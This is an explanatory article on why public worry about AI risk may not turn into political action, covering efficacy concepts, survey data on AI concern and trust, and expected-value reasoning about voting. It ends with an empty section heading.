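# Public Concern about AI Risk and the Feeling of Powerlessness

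## What concern, efficacy and disengagement mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, translating or planning. Many people worry about its effects on jobs, human autonomy, democracy and human rights, among other things, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted citizens about AI. Some people also fear that humanity could lose control of very capable systems. But worry about a public danger does not reliably lead to action. Climate change is a well-studied precedent. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (Hart and Feldman, 2016) reports that only about 10% of Americans had contacted government officials to ask for action on climate change.

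A common explanation for this gap is that people learn of a danger, conclude that they are powerless to affect it, and then give up, look away or stop caring. Psychologists and political scientists have studied parts of this explanation since the 1950s, mostly in contexts other than AI. Their terms are useful here because everyday words such as "apathy" cover several conditions with different causes.

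### Concern, salience and engagement

Concern means judging a risk to be serious and feeling worried about it. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks about or votes on. Engagement means following a public issue, discussing it, voting on it, donating, contacting officials or protesting.

Suppose a hospital porter tells a pollster that AI is a very serious risk and that it worries him. Asked to name the country's most important problems, he mentions rents and hospital waiting lists but not AI. In the past year he has read only headlines about AI, and he has never raised it with a friend or written to a politician. His concern is high, but salience and engagement are low. His answers don't show that he feels powerless, since he may simply find rents more pressing. Nor do they show that his concern has faded, since he may have been just as worried and inactive for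 years.

Concern about a risk can mean worrying about it or judging it to be serious, and the two don't always go together, since someone can rate a risk as high without worrying about it. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change...*, a study of worry and energy saving, describe worry as repeated anxious thoughts about a possible bad event. They consider it more personal than a judgement of seriousness, and so more likely to move people to act. Polls on AI include questions about both. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a Pew Research Center survey, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, and separately how high they rated its risks to society.

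### Two origins of the idea of efficacy

Efficacy is a belief about what a person, a group or an institution can bring about. The older line of work on it comes from election studies. Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller introduced political efficacy in *The Voter Decides* (1954), defining it as "the feeling that individual political action does have, or can have, an impact" on politics. *Political Efficacy* (Arzheimer, 2008) recounts that they expected it to explain why people of higher social standing vote more. Respondents to their 1952 survey agreed or disagreed with four statements: that officials care little what people like them think, that voting is their only way to have a say, that they have no say at all, and that politics is often too complicated to follow. The group had no theory behind these statements and chose them because they seemed relevant at the time.

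The statements turned out to mix two beliefs, as Robert Lane pointed out in 1959 and George Balch confirmed with survey data in 1974. Internal political efficacy is the belief that one is competent to understand politics and take part in it. A survey on AI might measure it by asking, "How well do you understand the policies your government could use to deal with risks from AI?" External political efficacy is the belief that institutions respond to what citizens want. The survey might measure this by asking, "How much attention do public officials pay to what people like you think about AI?"

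A seasoned campaigner may have high internal efficacy and very low external efficacy. Saris and Torcal (2009), in *Alternative measurement procedures and models for Political Efficacy*, treat the two as separate variables rather than parts of one broader concept. In the earlier studies they review, internal efficacy is more closely associated with taking part in politics, and external efficacy with trust and satisfaction. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since Arzheimer classifies the 1952 statement about voting as internal efficacy, while Saris and Torcal classify it as external.

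A low score may also be accurate. Daudt, van der Maesen and Mokken (1968), in *Political efficacy*, analysed a survey of 1,513 Amsterdam voters and found that people who had experienced how little they could do scored lower than their education would predict. They interpreted this to mean that many low scorers are aware that they have no significant influence. The same may hold for AI, where the feeling of powerlessness could just as easily be a fair estimate as a distortion.

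The second line of work began with the treatment of phobias. The psychologist Albert Bandura wanted to know why different therapies all reduced fearful avoidance. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguished self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out an action, from outcome expectancy, the estimate that the action will lead to a certain result. A patient may be sure that holding a spider would end the fear of spiders but doubt being able to hold one, in which case knowing about the cure does not help. Researchers on health warnings later used a concept closely related to outcome expectancy called response efficacy, the belief that an action, by oneself or by a government, would reduce the threat if taken.

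For AI, a survey question on self-efficacy could be "How confident are you that you could write to your elected representative about AI?" One on response efficacy could be "If the government required safety tests for the most advanced AI systems, how much would that reduce the risk of serious harm?"

Hart and Feldman combined the two traditions in their work on climate change by treating the beliefs as a sequence. A citizen has to feel able to write the letter, then expect politicians to respond to it, and then expect the resulting policy to work. (Their scale for internal efficacy includes confidence in being able to contact an official, so internal efficacy and self-efficacy overlap in practice.) Someone who says "I can't do anything about AI" could therefore mean that they wouldn't know how to start, that officials would ignore them, or that no law would help. The answer to a general question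 about powerlessness would not show which of these they meant.

### Efficacy in groups

Few people expect to change AI policy alone, so their beliefs about groups also matter. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal. A survey might ask, "If people who want stricter rules on AI campaigned together, how likely is it that they would get them?" Someone can think success is likely and still not take part. Moser and Seebauer (2022), in *Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?*, note that free-riders, who leave the work to others, may hold strong collective efficacy beliefs because they expect the others to succeed.

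Participative efficacy is the belief that one's own contribution makes a difference to whether the group succeeds. A survey could measure it with the question "How much would your taking part matter to the success of such a campaign?" *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (2013) presents three correlational studies as evidence that it is a distinct belief.

Labels for efficacy beliefs vary widely between studies. Gregersen and colleagues use "collective efficacy" for the likelihood that large numbers of people will actually save energy, and a different term for whether this would reduce climate change. Campbell, Kotcher and colleagues (2023), in *What motivates people to defend science*, regard participative efficacy as close to response efficacy. *Introducing and testing the personal-collective-governmental efficacy typology* (2023) separates seven efficacy beliefs in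 a survey of 556 people. Hamann, Wullenkord and colleagues (2024), in *Believing That We Can Change Our World for the Better*, propose a framework built on the agent, the action and the aim. Anyone comparing findings about "efficacy" therefore needs to check who is supposed to act, what they would do and what it should achieve.

### Fatalism, resignation, indifference and disillusionment

Low efficacy can affect people in different ways. In *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, Bandura (1982) proposed that people's responses depend on both their confidence in their own abilities and how they think the world responds to effort. Confident people act with assurance in a responsive environment, but in an unresponsive one they tend to become resentful, protest and try to change it. People who doubt themselves become apathetic and resigned if they see that nobody's efforts succeed. If they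 see similar people succeed, they blame themselves and become despondent.

People who believe that governments and companies will not listen to them about AI may either protest or disengage, depending on how capable they feel. Because ordinary citizens rarely see their neighbours influence AI policy, Bandura's scheme suggests that resignation is more likely than self-blame.

Four end states need separate names. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome is fixed whatever anyone does, presidents and chief executives included. Resignation is going along with something one dislikes because resisting it seems futile. An office worker who resents the AI tools at work and uses them anyway is resigned, yet may believe that the employer could drop them tomorrow. Indifference is low concern and low attention, with no belief that the outcome is fixed. Disillusionment is the loss of an earlier hope that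 action or institutions would work. All four kinds of people may tell a pollster that they have done nothing about AI in the past year. Their answers to other questions should differ:

| End state | "How worried are you about AI?" | "Could anyone still change how AI turns out?" | "Would it help if you objected?" | "Do you expect less from political action than you used to?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
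| Fatalism | Any level | No | No | Not necessarily |
| Resignation | Worried, or at least unhappy | Perhaps, but not people like me | No | Not necessarily |
| Indifference | Hardly at all | I suppose so | Never thought about it | No |
| Disillusionment | Often very | I used to think so | I doubt it now | Yes |

The states can overlap, and a disillusioned activist may well become a fatalist. Some inactive people fit none of the rows. According to Saris and Torcal, William Gamson argued around 1970 that citizens who feel influential may still stay passive if they trust the political system to deliver what they want. For example, someone who expects regulators to handle AI competently may see no need to write letters.

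### The claim as a chain

The claim about powerlessness has four steps: a person learns of a risk from AI, judges whether anyone can do anything about it, copes with the answer, and finally acts or withdraws. Gregersen and colleagues similarly assume that people's response to a threat depends on how they appraise the threat and their capacity to cope.

Learned helplessness is passivity after bad events that a person could not control. It would distort the second step, because the passivity persists when control becomes possible. At the third step, a person who sees no remedy is still afraid and may turn to what psychologists call fear control, which means managing the fear by avoiding, denying or dismissing the threat.

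The claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that concern stays high but does not lead to engagement. The stronger version is that concern itself falls because the person sees no use for it or cannot bear it. Evidence for the weaker version does not establish the stronger one. Hart and Feldman measured intentions to act, and Gregersen and colleagues measured reported energy-saving behaviour, so both studies bear mainly on the weaker version.

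AI is a hard case for anyone who hopes to keep the chain from breaking. A person worried about the climate can switch off appliances or walk short journeys, and can at least feel that this is a contribution. No household precaution does the same for advanced AI; declining to use a chatbot barely touches the risk. Even personal exposure is hard to manage, and 57% of the Americans whom Kennedy and colleagues surveyed reported little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. (That is a question about personal control. It does not measure political influence.)

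That leaves politics, where a few firms and governments make the main decisions. *Lost in Translation* describes officials as relying on the academics and business leaders who developed AI or invested in it, and notes that the firms' economic power already gives them political influence. The subject's technical language lowers internal efficacy. Doubts about government weaken response efficacy too. The Next Web (2026) reported that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively. Experts also dispute whether and when the gravest harms would arrive, so it is hard to tell if any action came in time.

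Bandura described much of this in 1982. He wrote that collective efficacy weakens when most people neither understand technologies nor expect to influence them, when efforts take a long time to show results, and when problems cross borders. The concentration of AI development in a few companies may also strengthen collective efficacy. Slowing climate change requires changes in millions of households and businesses, whereas changing course at a handful of AI companies could matter a great deal, if the public found a way to make that happen.

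### What different studies can show

Researchers test such a chain with three main designs. A cross-sectional survey questions many people once. Gregersen and colleagues used one with 44,387 respondents in 23 countries, and found that worry was more strongly associated with saving energy among people who expected the savings to work. This fits the weaker claim, but a single survey cannot establish whether the belief or the behavior came first. People may come to believe in saving energy because they already do it, or call it hopeless because they would rather not bother.

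A panel study questions the same people repeatedly. Moser and Seebauer surveyed 113 Austrian high school students before and after the first COVID-19 lockdown. Students who felt more able to deal with the pandemic also felt more able to deal with climate change afterwards, even when the researchers controlled for the students' earlier beliefs about the climate. A single survey would not have allowed that control. For AI, a panel could show whether people who feel powerless this year are less concerned next year. Annual polls of fresh samples cannot show this because they track only the average. Even in a panel, some outside event or trait could drive both changes.

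An experiment deals with that problem by assigning people at random. Hart and Feldman had 1,426 Americans read one of six versions of a news story on climate change, or nothing. A story about how many people are able to take political action raised internal efficacy from 4.51 to 4.87 on a seven-point scale, and a story about an unresponsive government lowered external efficacy from 3.35 to 3.02. The other four stories did not reliably shift any of the three beliefs. People with stronger efficacy beliefs were more willing to act, but this is only a correlation, because the experiment randomized the stories and not the beliefs. It also measured only what people intended to do in the next twelve months, which they may not carry out, and reading one short article is very different from feeling ignored for years.

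## What people say about AI risk and their own influence over it

Most Americans are worried about AI, and on most measures they are about as worried in late 2026 as at any time since 2023. This is only weak evidence against the idea that feeling powerless is making people less concerned, because nearly all polls on AI question different people each time. Pollsters have often asked how worried people are, but rarely whether they think they can influence what governments and companies do.

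### How concerned people are

In a national poll released on 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The headline figure of 73% combines the first two groups. In another September poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

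Quinnipiac asked about systems that could "potentially" threaten survival, so someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might well be somewhat concerned. The 38% is probably a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously. When asked to compare two dangers, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. In the polling behind the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), voters leaned towards seeing economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI escaping human control.

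Polls with different samples and wordings find that roughly six in ten Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 63% said "too quickly". Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters said the same about the use of AI.

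How much people want to slow AI development depends on how the pollster asks. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also reports a preference for slowing over stopping. But *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the survey. Bryson Gillette's respondents had just read descriptions of advanced AI and of the dispute over building it. They also rated each approach separately and could support several, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one.

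Support for rules is higher still. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, with 9% against. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Strict fatalism is probably uncommon, since a strict fatalist would have little reason to care about safety standards. But supporting a rule in a poll takes little effort, and people can do so without expecting the rule to pass.

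### Risk to society and risk to oneself

Americans see AI as more dangerous to society than to themselves. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 to rate how risky AI would be on a five-point scale. For society, 48.6% chose one of the top two points, compared with 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. By contrast, about a quarter expected large benefits for society, and about the same share expected them for themselves.

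Pew found a smaller gap in February 2026, when 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected it to have a negative effect on them personally. British adults who report good personal experiences with AI still worry about what it will do to society, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*.

Some of this gap is reasonable, since a nurse may be right that AI threatens other people's jobs more than her own. But human extinction would kill the respondents too, so those who rated AI as very risky for society but not for themselves were probably thinking of other harms, such as unemployment or false information. People who expect a danger to fall mainly on others also have less reason to act, and an analyst could easily mistake their inaction for resignation.

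### Control over AI in one's own life

In a Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, which Kennedy and colleagues ran from 9 to 15 June 2025, 57% reported having little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. According to the website New Space Economy, 61% in the same survey wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and 17% were comfortable with the control they had. In a 2024 Pew survey, 55% wanted more control.

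In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans a similar question about medicine. *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* reports that 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care, 16% thought they had some, and 17% thought they had a good deal. 63% wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with the amount they had.

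These questions are about people as workers, customers and patients, and don't measure influence over AI policy. An accountant whose firm has put an AI assistant on every computer may have no control over whether AI is used in her life, but still expect her campaign for a new state law to succeed next year. A retired farmer who has never used a chatbot could report plenty of control and still think that politicians ignore him. In most people, a sense of control over AI in their own lives may well go together with a sense of influence over policy, but researchers would have to ask about both to find out.

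### Trust in governments and companies

Another possible stand-in for felt influence is confidence in government. The 67% of Americans who had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, were up from 62% in 2024. The overall figure hides two large movements in opposite directions:

| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 2026 |
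|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so answers to the question evidently reflect what people think of the party in power. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest shifted similarly, falling from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rising from 45% to 56% among Republicans between late 2024 and August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

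That makes confidence in government a poor measure of powerlessness. A Democrat who distrusts the present administration may think another one would regulate AI well, and so have a reason to vote rather than give up. But few of AP-NORC's respondents thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a survey that asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. "About the same" was a more common answer on AI regulation, at 24%, than on any other area. Those respondents may not see changing the government as much of a remedy.

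Trust in companies is no higher. Quinnipiac's September poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot. Pew found in both 2024 and 2026 that 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

### Influence over decisions about AI

Two surveys have come closer to asking about influence. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by phone (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026) whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. Only 5% thought they did, the same share as when Quinnipiac asked the question a year earlier. The share who thought they did not rose from 37% to 47% over that year, while the share who did not know enough to say fell from 54% to 46% (Quinnipiac University Poll,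 2026).

Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, researchers for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel. They asked whether people felt that current decisions about AI, and how it affects their lives, represent their views and values. Half did not feel represented and 27% did, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The share who felt unrepresented rose with age, from 40% of those aged 18 to 24 to 57% of those aged 65 to 74.

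Whether people feel represented is about as close as the polls get to measuring external political efficacy, but the two differ. People can feel represented without having any influence if those in charge happen to agree with them, and someone who feels unrepresented may still be confident that a good campaign would change things.

Many Britons want a say in decisions about AI. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which only 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. According to TechRound, a British business site, 52% wanted public involvement before AI enters public services, and 20% would leave the decision to technical specialists. People who want a say probably don't believe that having one is pointless.

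None of these pollsters asked people something like "How much influence can people like you have over what the government does about AI?" Eom and colleagues call it essential to understand whether the public feel they influence AI's development, but they report no results on it. The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He fits the argument about powerlessness exactly, but nobody knows how many Americans would say the same.

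There is better evidence on whether people think advanced AI is inevitable. Bryson Gillette asked respondents about "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals across many tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best of them at almost everything. Three-quarters thought developers would build expert-level AI, and 67% thought they would build superhuman AI. Only 15% expected something to prevent expert-level AI, and 23% expected something to prevent superhuman AI.

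Expecting a technology to arrive is not the same as thinking its effects are fixed, and nearly three-quarters of the same people supported slow, heavily regulated development. The survey also allows a rough check on whether expectation dampens opposition. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on a 16-question quiz about what AI can already do:

| Views on superhuman AI | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
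|---|---|---|---|
| Expect that developers will build it | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Want it never built, or built only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

If people stopped objecting to whatever they thought was coming, the second row should show the opposite pattern. But this comparison is between groups, and knowledge of AI may raise both figures, so it does not rule out that some individuals object less because they see no way to stop what is coming.

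Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by an advocacy group, includes a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance. The two figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have held both views. Some of them may be resigned to AI, but others may find it useful and still want it to develop more slowly.

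### How high AI ranks

All these questions are about AI alone, so the answers show little about how important it is to people relative to other issues. When AP-NORC asked how important various government goals for AI were, about half of adults rated promoting innovation as highly important, compared with eight in ten for protecting workers. These results only rank goals for AI against each other, and few 2026 surveys rank AI itself against rents, health care or immigration.

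The indirect signs are mixed. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* (2025). Data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, became an issue in several major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. But only half of Bryson Gillette's respondents had often thought about AI's long-term effects on society, though most were concerned about them. Without a proper ranking, it is hard to say how far salience lags behind concern or whether the gap is growing.

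### Whether concern is falling

Pew has the longest series of surveys, asking since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned. In a survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both, according to the polling company SSRS. Alec Tyson and Emma Kikuchi of Pew had already reported 52% more concerned in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and the figure has stayed around that level since.

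Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% and then 47%.

| Pollster | View of AI | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, reported by SSRS | More concerned than excited about its growing use | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
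| Gallup | Does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Ada Lovelace Institute (UK) | Concerned about its use to assess welfare claims | 44% (2022/23) | 59% (2024/25) |

The stronger version of the claim about powerlessness predicts that concern itself will fade. Gallup did measure a fall between 2023 and 2025, but it reversed within a year. If powerlessness had caused the fall, we would expect people to have felt more powerful in 2026, and the little evidence available suggests they felt less so. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly slipped from 31% to 27% in Gallup's figures, and confidence in government regulation was lower than in 2024. Expected job losses are a likelier reason for the return of concern, since the share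 expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79% in the same year.

Concern also rose in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about six uses of AI in both 2022/23 and 2024/25. People saw the benefits as outweighing the concerns for five of them in the earlier survey and three in the later one. The share who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI increased from 62% to 72%.

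The main contrary evidence comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose pollster found that the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. This is compatible with the other trends, because people can feel less worried about AI and still judge that it does harm. Worry could fall without a drop in perceived harm if people were managing their fear by avoiding the subject. It could also happen if they had got used to AI, and the same polling finds more optimism among those who use AI tools most.

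The Rutgers researchers' figures fit neither story well. In their survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, half described themselves as worried about AI, and so did 48% of daily users, so familiarity does not seem to calm people much. The share who were angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Angry people have not stopped caring. (Rutgers used an online sample that was not randomly selected, which makes its percentages less reliable than Pew's.)

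### Whether individuals are giving up

Average concern about AI can hold steady or rise even as many people give up. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 adults were worried last year but have since given up and stopped thinking about AI, while 120 others have become worried for the first time. A poll would show concern up by two points, the same as if 20 people had become worried and no one had given up.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has data that follow individuals, though only for a few months. It surveyed 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore gives the change between the two full samples and also the average change in the answers of the people interviewed twice:

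| View | Feb–Mar 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change among the same people, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

Because the interval includes zero, any change in the same people's pessimism about AI over these four months could be chance. But they did turn sharply against data centres. This may be because people get engaged where they have some influence, and a data centre is perhaps the one part of the AI industry that residents can hope to block at a council meeting. Electricity bills and local news coverage could explain the change just as well.

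The center also measured the correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact on the country. It was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to everyone else. Some of the difference is ordinary noise, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. But a fair number of people could still have moved in each direction while the average hardly changed, and some of those who became less pessimistic could have been giving up. Annenberg's data do not show whether they were, because neither survey asked people how much influence they thought they had.

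To settle whether feeling powerless makes people less concerned about AI, a panel would need to survey the same people at least three times over several years. It would ask how concerned they were, how much influence they felt they had and what they had done about AI, with a separate question for each kind of efficacy. Researchers would then compare people who were equally worried at the start and see whether those who felt powerless lost more of their concern. They need to start equally worried because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whether or not they feel powerless. Dropouts could also distort the results, since people who have given up on influencing AI may also be tired of surveys about it. Annenberg limited this risk by keeping 93% of its first sample.

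Pew may already have some of the data for such a study. It surveys a panel of people who answer its questions regularly. In June 2025 it asked them how concerned they were about AI and how much control they had over its use in their lives, and in June 2026 it asked about concern again. Some members probably answered both surveys. Linking their answers would show whether, among people who were equally concerned in 2025, those who felt they had little control were less concerned a year later than the others. This would test only the role of personal control.

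## Why one person's effort seems not to count

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who saw nothing he could do about AI, may have been right about his own influence. One person's vote, letter or donation almost never decides what a government does, and people can reach this conclusion by calm reasoning. Economists and political scientists have studied this reasoning since the 1950s. It holds up well for people who care only about themselves, but much less well for those who care about others.

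### The free-rider problem

The economist Anthony Downs set out the problem for voting in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Voting takes time and a single vote hardly ever changes who wins, so a citizen who votes only for personal gain should stay at home. Mancur Olson, another economist, extended the reasoning to groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign wins cleaner air, everyone breathes it, including people who did nothing. Each person therefore does best to leave the work to others, which is called free-riding. If everyone does this, the campaign fails even though they all wanted it to succeed.

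Safer AI is a good of this kind, because a law that made advanced AI less dangerous would protect people who had never heard of it as well as those who campaigned for it. Olson also argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. An AI company that would lose $1 billion under a new rule has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. Ten million citizens who would each gain $200 from the rule have twice as much at stake in total, but none of them would hire a lobbyist to gain $200.

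People may stay out of a campaign because they expect it to succeed without them, or because they expect it to fail even if they join. Both groups think their own effort would change nothing, but only the second feels powerless in the usual sense.

### What a single vote is worth

In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook turned Downs's reasoning into a formula. A person should act if

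pB + D > C

where p is the chance that the action decides the outcome, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the cost of acting. D is the satisfaction of acting, or of having done one's duty, whatever the result.

A voter who has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and who would be $10,000 better off if her candidate won, has an expected return from voting of a tenth of a cent. That is less than the bus fare to the polling station, so unless she enjoys voting or feels obliged to vote, she would be better off staying at home.

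Her answer changes if she cares about other people. In *Why it can be rational to vote* (2012), the statistician Andrew Gelman imagines that the better candidate would improve life by the equivalent of $50 for each of 300 million Americans, or $15 billion in total. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at only ten cents of her own, B is $1.5 billion and pB is $150, which is well worth an hour of her time. The argument, which Gelman developed with Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan, works because a larger population makes a decisive vote less likely but increases the number of people who benefit from one, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

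Now suppose that the $50 depends on a law to make AI safer. Electing her candidate raises the chance that the law passes by 10 percentage points, and if it passes there is a 30% chance that it works:

| What the voter counts | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own gain | $10,000 × 1/10,000,000 | $0.001 |
| Everyone's gain, at a tenth of its value | $1.5 billion × 1/10,000,000 | $150 |
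| The same, if the law must first pass | $150 × 0.1 | $15 |
| The same, if the law must also work | $15 × 0.3 | $4.50 |

Most people would want more than $4.50 for an hour of their time. A voter can weigh taxes, schools and AI in a single trip to the polling station, but a letter to a senator about AI has to be worth writing for its effect on AI alone.

### Which numbers are guesses

The chance of casting a decisive vote has the best evidence behind it, because researchers can compare their estimates with real election results. The estimates still vary enormously. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett, 2020) discusses an example by the philosopher Jason Brennan in which a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion, about 122 million people vote, and each has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. One more vote for her is then worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. If each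 voter's chance of supporting her is 50% instead, the same vote is worth over a million dollars.

Barnett blames Brennan's method, which treats each voter as a separate coin toss. With that many tosses, a candidate who is one point ahead practically cannot lose, whereas real candidates with small leads lose fairly often. His more cautious estimate supposes that a million other people will vote and that the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Barnett assumes that at least half of such upsets are by less than ten points. (In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, 11 of 12 were.) This gives at least a 5% chance that the favourite ends up with between 45% and 50% of the vote. There are about 50,000 possible vote counts in that range, and a tie should be at least as likely as any other because it is closest to what the polls predicted. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5% divided by 50,000,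 or one in a million.

More generally, the chance that one vote is decisive is at least one divided by the number of citizens, and about five times that if the race is even. Barnett also points out that a decisive vote only makes or breaks a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, such a vote is worth half as much as it seems, and the $4.50 above falls to $2.25.

The benefit is much harder to estimate. Science News' *Counting how votes count* describes the payoff to the whole country as impossible to calculate precisely. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2008), in *Vote for Charity's Sake*, estimated that voting in a battleground state may be like giving others $30,000 to $50,000. Gelman's figure of $50 per person gives a total of only $1,500, counting benefits to strangers in full.

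The range is even wider for AI. If an effective law would lower each American's risk of dying in an AI disaster by 1 in 10,000, and a life is worth $10 million, then each person gains $1,000 instead of $50, and the $4.50 becomes $90. No one can rule out that the 1 in 10,000 figure is a hundred times too high or too low.

A person's effort could also do harm. A reader of Gelman's post objected that voters are as likely to be wrong as right about which candidate is better, which would make the expected benefit of voting zero. Gelman replied that a vote is decisive only if everyone else is tied, and a tie gives voters no reason to distrust their own judgement. That is fair, but people may have other reasons to distrust their judgement about AI, since experts disagree about which rules would help. Someone who is 60% sure that a law would do good, and thinks it would otherwise do equal harm, should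 expect only a fifth of the benefit.

### Why AI adds steps

The voter's 10% and 30% are made up, and they summarize a long series of events. Her candidate has to introduce a bill, Congress has to pass it, regulators have to enforce it, companies have to comply, developers abroad have to accept similar limits, and the rules have to address the danger that actually arises. If each of these six steps had an even chance, the chance of all six would be 1 in 64. Climate policy involves many of the same steps, but partial success is worth more there, because every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air helps a little. A rule that restrains nine AI companies may achieve much less if the tenth builds the dangerous system anyway.

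Multiplying the chances of each step can make things look more hopeless than they are. The steps are not independent, since a government that passed a strict law against the industry's wishes would probably enforce it too. There are also several routes to safer AI, including state laws, court cases and companies' own policies. If three unrelated routes each had a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 9%.

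Some people would still ignore a chance as small as one in 10 million. Barnett quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's reply about nuclear engineers. Each of a reactor's many components might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. Engineers who ignored every risk that small would soon have a catastrophe. Parfit argues that high stakes can make tiny chances matter, but a citizen can't tell from his argument which letters are worth writing.

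### Believing that one's own part matters

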